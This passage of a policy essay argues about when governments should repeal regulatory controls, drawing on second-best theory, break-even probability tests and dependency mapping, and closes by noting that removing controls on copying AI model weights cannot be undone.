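The Competitive Enterprise Institute objects that OMB presumes a regulation is legitimate once the government identifies a market failure. The institute wants a presumption against regulation, arguing that government action creates its own perverse incentives and unintended consequences. Second-best reasoning can make this problem worse, because anyone defending a bad rule can say that another control might depend on it. Nobody can prove that none does, so the rule could stay forever.

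A control's usefulness to others may become clear only after it is removed. The people who know most about that usefulness may work in another agency, or may not realise that they rely on the control. If reviewers had to identify every such dependency in advance to justify keeping a control, a government would remove some controls it badly needs.

Economic theory doesn't settle who is right, since Ng and Lipsey disagree about what officials should do when they know too little. Lipsey adds that correcting a small departure from the ideal rule is more likely to do harm than correcting a large one, though the harm may also be small. This suggests starting with the worst controls. A repeal quota encourages agencies to do the opposite, because the easiest way to reach ten repeals is to pick ten minor rules that few people will defend.

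The break-even probability is a better test than a fixed presumption because it varies with what is at stake. If L is 70, anyone proposing to remove the control has to show that p is below 19%. If L is 200, they have to show that p is below 7%. If the government could restore the control within weeks, L might be only 10, and removal would pass the test unless p were above 75%.

Whoever proposes removing a control should have to draw the dependency map, which is a task small enough to finish. If the map shows nothing that relies on the control, anyone who still objects should have to name another control that would suffer and explain how. An objector could also use either of the two reasons that Lehmann (2008) gives, in *Using a Policy Mix for Pollution Control*, for using several policies against one problem. Several failures may reinforce each other, so that each needs its own remedy, or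 the ideal single policy may cost too much to put into practice. Without a reason of that sort, the older advice in environmental economics to keep one good policy and abolish the rest has some merit.

A successful objection to removing a control shouldn't protect it permanently. Once an objector has shown that inspectors need the buyer's name from a licence form, the government can require sellers to send inspectors the name directly and set a date to review the licence again. The objector can't use the same argument at that review, because inspectors will no longer need the form to get the name.

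If a regulator could bring back a form next month, it is reasonable to remove it unless someone can identify who uses it. But if a control on copying model weights is removed, no later rule can retrieve the copies people make. Anyone who wants to remove that control should first have to finish mapping what depends on it and have a replacement running.
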